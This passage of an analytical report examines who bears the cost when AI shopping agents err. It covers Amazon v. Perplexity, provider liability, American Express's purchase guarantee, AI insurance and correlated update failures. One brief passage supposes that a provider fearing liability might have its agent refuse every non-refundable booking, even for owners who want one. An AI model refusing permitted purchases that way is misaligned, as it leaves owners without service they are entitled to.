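*Amazon v. Perplexity* is partly about how far a merchant can enforce a block on shopping agents. The assistant in Perplexity's browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon through its owner's account. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar state law. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

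The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet runs on the owner's computer and opens Amazon's pages there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. On these facts, the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

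Amazon has since turned to contract law, an option the court expressly left open. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's agent, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Muse users saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions they had agreed to as Amazon customers. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

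Amazon says it blocked Muse because Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses Amazon's personalised pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon did not cite refunds as a reason. It also sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, so it would have reasons to keep other agents out even if they never made a mistake. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that agents' errors lead merchants to block them, but it shows that a large merchant can block an agent.

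The Ninth Circuit's ruling does little to settle who pays for a bad purchase. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead. He also expects courts to look more closely at how a provider helps its users and, at some undefined point, to treat the provider as the one acting. Because the decision relied on where the software ran, it gives providers a legal reason to run agents on owners' devices, whether or not that makes purchases safer.

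### Provider liability and its side effects

The provider can prevent many errors that nobody else can. If it has to pay whenever its agent misreads a fare, it has a reason to test updates, train models to notice missing conditions, and stop its agents when non-refundable purchases suddenly double. Owners never see most of this work, so they can't reward it by choosing a better agent.

Liability gives a provider with little money a much weaker incentive to build safe agents. Consider a start-up with $100,000 and a 1% chance that its next update will cause 10,000 errors at $300 each, or $3 million. A $20,000 test would remove the risk, and it is worthwhile because the expected loss is $30,000. But the start-up can't lose more than its $100,000, so its own expected loss is only $1,000, and it skips the test. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. The start-up can also undercut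 a richer competitor that does run the test.

Shavell's responses to this problem include extending liability to another party with some control over the company, requiring minimum assets, regulating safety, and using criminal law. For shopping agents, the other party could be the wallet company that gives the start-up access to payments. If the wallet company were liable, it would want to see test results before letting the start-up's agents buy anything. A minimum-asset rule would be simpler, but it would keep out small providers with good agents. A law could instead require insurance.

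Provider liability can also lead to too much spending on preventing mistakes. When the traveller cancels, she loses $560, but the airline keeps the money and may resell the seat, so society as a whole loses less than $560. Similarly, when her agent pays $50 too much, the seller gains that $50. A provider that had to cover such losses in full might spend more on preventing them than they cost society. However, a seller that profits from agents' mistakes has a reason to cause them, and owners would pay for an agent that avoids them.

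According to Shavell, uncertain legal standards can also lead a company to take excessive care, because it fears a court will wrongly find it negligent. An agent provider might refuse to book any non-refundable ticket, even for an owner who wants the cheapest fare and is certain to travel.

A provider's easiest way to escape liability may be to make the owner approve every transaction. If her approval moves the loss to her, the provider can stop spending its $3. She can then spend $10 on checking, for a total cost of $13, or approve without reading, for a total cost of $12. Approving without reading is cheaper, so errors stay at 4% and she is no better off than if she had been liable from the start.

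The law could prevent this by letting approval shift the loss only for facts that the screen displayed clearly. Owners could also choose when the agent has to ask. Wagman suggests conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." If the agent asked about one purchase in ten, the owner's checking would cost an average of $1 a purchase. If those questions caught enough errors to bring the rate down to 1%, the total would be $4, less than with the provider's care alone. However, the agent would have to identify which purchases were risky, and it would not flag a fare it had misread as acceptable.

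### Dividing the loss by control

Yao's proposal divides fault according to who planned the harmful step, which is meant to give everyone a reason to take care. Yao applies this division to stages of a transaction, so one purchase can contain both a step the owner controlled and one the agent chose. If the traveller's recorded instruction included "refundable" and the agent ignored it, the provider would pay. If the airline mislabelled the fare, the airline would pay. If she never mentioned refunds, she would normally bear the loss.

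A rule that the provider pays unless the instruction was vague comes closest to the cheapest result in the careless-owner example. But someone has to read the log and decide what counts as vague, which can easily cost more than a $300 error.

Fixed rules would make such a system cheaper to run. In 2015, the card networks only had to know whether a merchant's terminal could read a chip, so they didn't investigate how careful the merchant had been. A rule for agents could similarly depend on whether the provider recorded a condition that appears in the owner's messages, and whether the merchant's signed offer met it. Some cases would be decided wrongly, but everyone would know in advance what to do to avoid paying.

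Wagman wants companies to decide in advance who bears losses, for example by asking who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. But Wagman doubts that private standards bodies will do this well, because each participant would prefer that someone else pay. The chip-card liability shift is a partial counterexample. Card networks could impose it because banks and merchants both depended on them. The networks have less power over agent providers, whose agents can also pay by bank transfer or stablecoin.

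Each allocation rewards different safety measures:

| Who pays | Measures it rewards | How someone might avoid the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Clear instructions, low spending caps, choosing agents with good published test results | Owners stop delegating purchases |
| Merchant | Clear fare conditions, prompt confirmations, easy returns | Merchants block agents or raise prices |
| Provider | Better models, testing, monitoring, refusing suspicious offers | Providers ask for approval of everything or keep few assets |
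| Whoever controlled the failed step | Recording conditions, keeping logs, describing products accurately | Each party designs its records to blame another |

### Losses that owners never notice

A provider pays only for errors that owners notice and report. Suppose owners notice half of the errors and report half of those, so the provider pays for a quarter of them. Without care, it expects to pay $3 a purchase (a 4% chance of error × a $300 loss × 0.25). With care, it expects to pay 75 cents. Taking care costs $3 a purchase and saves $2.25, so the provider is better off being careless even though the law makes it fully liable. In this example, it takes care only if it has to pay for more than a third of its errors.

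Shavell describes a standard remedy for cases where an injurer pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes: a court can multiply damages by 1/*q*. If *q* is a quarter, the provider would pay $1,200 for each $300 error it was held liable for, and taking care would be worthwhile again. But someone would have to estimate *q*, and a false complaint would also earn $1,200.

Many owners will not pursue small losses even when they notice them. Shavell shows that this can be wasteful. In his example, someone could prevent a harm for a hundredth of the loss it causes. If suing costs more than that loss, no victim sues, so nobody prevents the harm. Cheap refund procedures matter because few people would go to court over a $30 mistake.

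Multiplying damages has no effect when owners never complain. Under all four allocations, the traveller bears the $50 she overpays when her agent bargains badly or her provider steers her towards an option that earns it a commission, because she doesn't know she has lost the money.

Shavell argues that liability works best when victims can see how they were harmed, and that regulation may be better when the state has to look for the harm. A regulator or an independent tester could give many agents the same shopping tasks and publish what each one paid. Owners could then see some of the quality now hidden from them, and providers would have a reason to build agents that bargain harder, even if owners still bore every loss.

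## Guarantees and insurance for agent errors

A company can also promise in advance to pay for errors it did not cause. A card company might do this to attract customers, and an insurer does it for a premium. The best-known promise of this kind is Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which American Express announced on 14 April 2026. If a registered AI agent buys something its owner did not ask for, American Express intends to credit the owner for the cost.

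### What American Express has promised

Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026) the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and whose agent buys a non-refundable red pair. She would not have to pay for them. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets these conditions:

- She pays with a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its software kit for agent purchases.
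- The agent has sent American Express her "authenticated purchase intent", a record of her instructions that she confirmed after proving her identity.
- The purchase deviates from that record.
- She has first tried to return the item to the merchant, where a return is possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. It may reject a claim if the instruction was too subjective to check, such as a request for the "best" hotel. Gebb told This Week in Fintech that the guarantee would apply if an agent accidentally overspent its budget, but not if a customer disliked what she had ordered.

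The traveller could therefore recover her $560 if her confirmed instructions included "refundable" and the airline refused to take the ticket back. Regulation Z and the card networks' dispute rules would probably give her nothing for the same mistake. As with a signed mandate, she would have no claim if the record she confirmed left out "refundable". Gebb expects agents to get better at summarising instructions.

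The guarantee does not appear to be in force yet. According to the April announcement, American Express would offer it "in the future". *美國運通公開AI購物授權框架，代買前先確認條件* (林, 2026) reports that on 14 October the company's website still listed the guarantee as a plan, without full terms or a list of registered agents. By then, American Express had published its method for recording instructions. The cardholder confirms conditions such as a budget, preferred merchants and an expiry date, and the agent exchanges proof of that confirmation for a limited payment token.

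ChatGPT Wallet became the first service to use the American Express kit. Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reports that Wallet purchases keep the card's existing protections, but does not mention the new guarantee. The guarantee might add little to these purchases, because the owner confirms the final cart. If American Express treated that cart as her intent, she could claim only for something that changed after she approved it. The guarantee would be worth more to an owner who approves only the instruction.

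### What merchants and agent providers would pay

Gebb said American Express would back the merchant as well as the cardholder if the agent alone was at fault. But the published terms promise money only to the cardholder and do not rule out a chargeback against the merchant.

Merchants would also bear part of the cost when they accept returns. If a shop takes back the red shoes, it loses the sale and has to restock them, and American Express pays little or nothing. If the shop refuses, American Express credits the customer. A shop with a generous returns policy would therefore bear more of the cost of agents' mistakes than one with a strict policy.

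It is also unclear whether American Express could recover its money from the agent provider. According to 林, a developer must sign an agreement with American Express before its agent can use the system, and a confidentiality agreement before seeing the full specifications. The first agreement could require the provider to repay the cost of errors. If it doesn't, the provider loses nothing directly, although American Express could remove an agent that caused too many claims. Gebb expects American Express to track the record of each type of agent.

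### Why Visa and Mastercard cannot easily copy it

American Express calls its business a "closed loop" because it acts as the issuer, the network and the acquirer. It approves the payment, deals directly with the cardholder and the merchant, and earns money from both. It can also compare the owner's instructions with the merchant's record of the order.

To make the same promise, Visa and Mastercard would have to pay for errors themselves or persuade thousands of card-issuing banks to do so. Gebb said of other payment technology companies that "none of them answer the phone". A bank could offer the guarantee to its own cardholders, but it would know less about the merchant's side of the sale and would share the card fees with others. JPMorgan, one of the largest issuers, instead blocks agents from shopping with card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan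 Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

If American Express earned $6 on each $300 purchase, it would lose money overall by refunding more than 2% of them in full. Asked about the cost in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026), Gebb says that agents will improve and that customers who trust them will spend more through American Express. So the guarantee is partly a marketing expense. The company has reserved the right to change the terms at any time.

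### Insurance for businesses that use agents

Businesses can buy protection from insurers. Cowbell, an American insurer, will sell a policy for small and medium-sized businesses from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) explains that the policy applies to an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. It can cover the business's own losses as well as claims by other people. This is roughly how the announced cover would apply to purchases:

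| What happens | Would the policy pay? |
|---|---|
| An agent pays a supplier twice without approval, and the supplier goes bankrupt before repaying | Probably, as a direct transaction loss |
| An agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up large charges for AI use | Probably, as a runaway cost |
| An agent orders the wrong part, and the seller refuses a return | Unclear, because the business has a part of some value |
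| An agent pays 5% more than a better bargainer would have | Probably not, because no control failed |

The duplicate payment is one of Cowbell's own examples, according to *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026). Cowbell decides whom to insure by assessing how closely a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls limit them. It will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators have not approved the wording or prices. Neither Bacudo nor Insurance Journal gives a premium or a maximum payout.

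In January, Armilla, which sells AI insurance through the Lloyd's market in London, raised its maximum cover to $25 million per organisation and extended its cover for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that one of Armilla's earlier policies would have covered Air Canada's chatbot mistake only if the chatbot had performed far worse than expected.

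The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with certification. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC sets a standard called AIUC-1, independent auditors try to make an agent fail or leak data, and the premium depends on how safe the agent is. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a newer company, Harbor, plans to monitor a business's agents, block bad actions and carry some of the remaining risk.

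### What ordinary policies leave out

Many businesses may assume that their existing insurance covers their agents. Insurers call a risk "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. AIUC sells an alternative, so it benefits if businesses worry about silent cover. But silent cover is a problem for both sides, because the insurer has not charged for the risk and the customer cannot be sure of being paid.

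Insurers have started to settle whether their policies cover AI, often by excluding it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. It lets insurers remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury linked to generative AI from general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The exclusion would make little difference to the $560 ticket, because those policies do not normally cover a purely financial loss like hers.

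Changes to professional liability and technology policies matter more here, because those policies can cover money a customer loses through bad service. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that professional liability insurers had not addressed AI in their policies but began during 2025 to either cover it explicitly or exclude it absolutely. A shopping service could therefore lose its cover for agent errors when it renews its policy.

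Cyber insurance is also a poor fit for agent errors. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. When an agent misreads an invoice, there is no unauthorised access, because the agent has its owner's permission to use the system. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording.

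A business with several policies may still have to wait while its insurers argue over which should pay. Chaucer, an insurer, and Armilla have tried to prevent this by selling their cyber, technology and AI cover together, with rules set in advance for dividing a loss (Araullo, 2026, *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*).

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

An insurer that cannot tell good agents from bad ones will attract too many bad ones, a problem called adverse selection. In the earlier example, where each error costs $300, a careful provider's agent causes an average loss of $3 a purchase and a careless provider's agent $12. If an insurer covers equal numbers of purchases from each and charges everyone the average loss, the premium is $7.50 a purchase. Some careful providers will find this too much for a $3 risk and leave. The insurer then has to raise its price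 towards $12, which drives out more careful providers.

American Express could face the same problem if people used its cards mainly for purchases they didn't trust their agents with. Registration helps if it checks how well an agent follows instructions as well as who made it.

Moral hazard means that people take less care once somebody else pays for their mistakes. The careless provider could become careful by spending $3 a purchase, which would prevent three errors in every hundred purchases. But if its insurance covers every error for a fixed premium, the provider saves no money by preventing them.

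The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured provider still pays. With a deductible of *D* dollars per error, the extra care saves the provider 0.03 × *D* per purchase, so spending $3 on it is worthwhile only if *D* is more than $100. The insurer could therefore cover almost $200 of each loss and still leave the provider a reason to be careful. It could also charge a lower premium to providers that take the extra care, if it can check that they do.

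### One faulty update, a million wrong purchases

Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one customer's accident doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose an insurer covers a million purchases in a month, each with a 1% chance of a $300 error. It expects to pay for 10,000 errors, or $3 million. If the errors are independent, the number will almost always be within about 200 of 10,000, and the total within about $60,000 of $3 million. If the insurer collects $3.3 million, it can be confident of paying every claim, leaving aside its running costs.

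Now suppose a faulty update makes the agent ignore refund conditions, and nobody notices until the month is over. If all million purchases go wrong at $300 each, the insurer owes $300 million at once, about 90 times what it collected. Armilla's $25 million limit would cover a twelfth of that. Selling more policies for the same agent does not help, because the loss on two million purchases would be $600 million.

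Spreading policies over ten different agents reduces an insurer's risk only if the agents do not share a fault. Ten shopping services may all use the same model, so the insurer has to track which developer's model each customer uses as well as who the customers are.

The premium for this risk need not be very high. If there is a 1% chance of such an update each year, the expected cost is $3 million a year, or 25 cents on each of 12 million purchases. But the insurer also needs $300 million available. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, it would add $15 million a year, or $1.25 a purchase. A large card company or a group of reinsurers, which insure insurers, could perhaps raise the money. A start-up with $10 million could not do it alone. Harbor raised that amount, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent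 Risk* (2026).

An insurer can cap its total payout, but then the uncovered losses fall on whoever would have borne them without insurance. Requiring providers to release updates in stages would do more good. If only 1% of purchases used the new version until somebody had checked the results, the same fault would cost $3 million instead of $300 million.

### Can insurers act as safety regulators?

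That sort of requirement is why some researchers hope insurers will do part of a regulator's job. An insurer can charge careless providers more, refuse to cover an agent that fails an audit, and use claims from many businesses to learn which precautions work. A post on the website of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant also protects her neighbours, and although she has no reason to count their benefit, an insurer that covers the whole street does.

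An insurer could have reason to test a model that many shopping services share, even if no single service would. Suppose a $100,000 test would save each of 50 services $5,000 in errors. No service would pay for the test on its own, but an insurer that covered all 50 would save $250,000 in claims. Compulsory insurance could also reach small providers that are judgment-proof, meaning they could never pay for the losses they might cause, because their premiums would be based on those losses.

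The main objection is that insurers have little experience to base their prices on. Car insurers can use decades of accident records, whereas an agent's provider may replace its model several times during a one-year policy. New agents can also spread quickly. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* reports that the open-source agent now called OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, and that by March more than 260,000 developers had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Laboratory tests can only partly substitute for claims data, because many errors never lead to claims.

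The objection is much stronger for rare disasters than for everyday mistakes. An agent that makes 10,000 purchases with a 1% error rate produces about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a fifth. A popular agent could make that many purchases in a day, so an insurer could reprice a new model quickly if owners reported errors promptly. But an insurer would learn very little from five years without a disastrous update. Even if the chance of one were 45% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of five clean years (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Insurers can therefore reward a lower rate of wrong purchases more easily than they can judge how likely a $300 million accident is, although they can demand staged releases without knowing the exact odds.

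It is also easier for insurers to exclude agents from coverage than to make them safer, and many are now excluding them. Insurers have no reason to prevent losses that their customers don't have to pay. If a provider's terms cap its liability to owners at $240, its insurer gains little from preventing a $560 mistake, and it gains nothing from better bargaining if no owner can claim for a poor price. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms together with compulsory insurance for certain uses. Shopping agents would need both, because a provider that owes its customers almost nothing can meet an insurance requirement with a very cheap policy.
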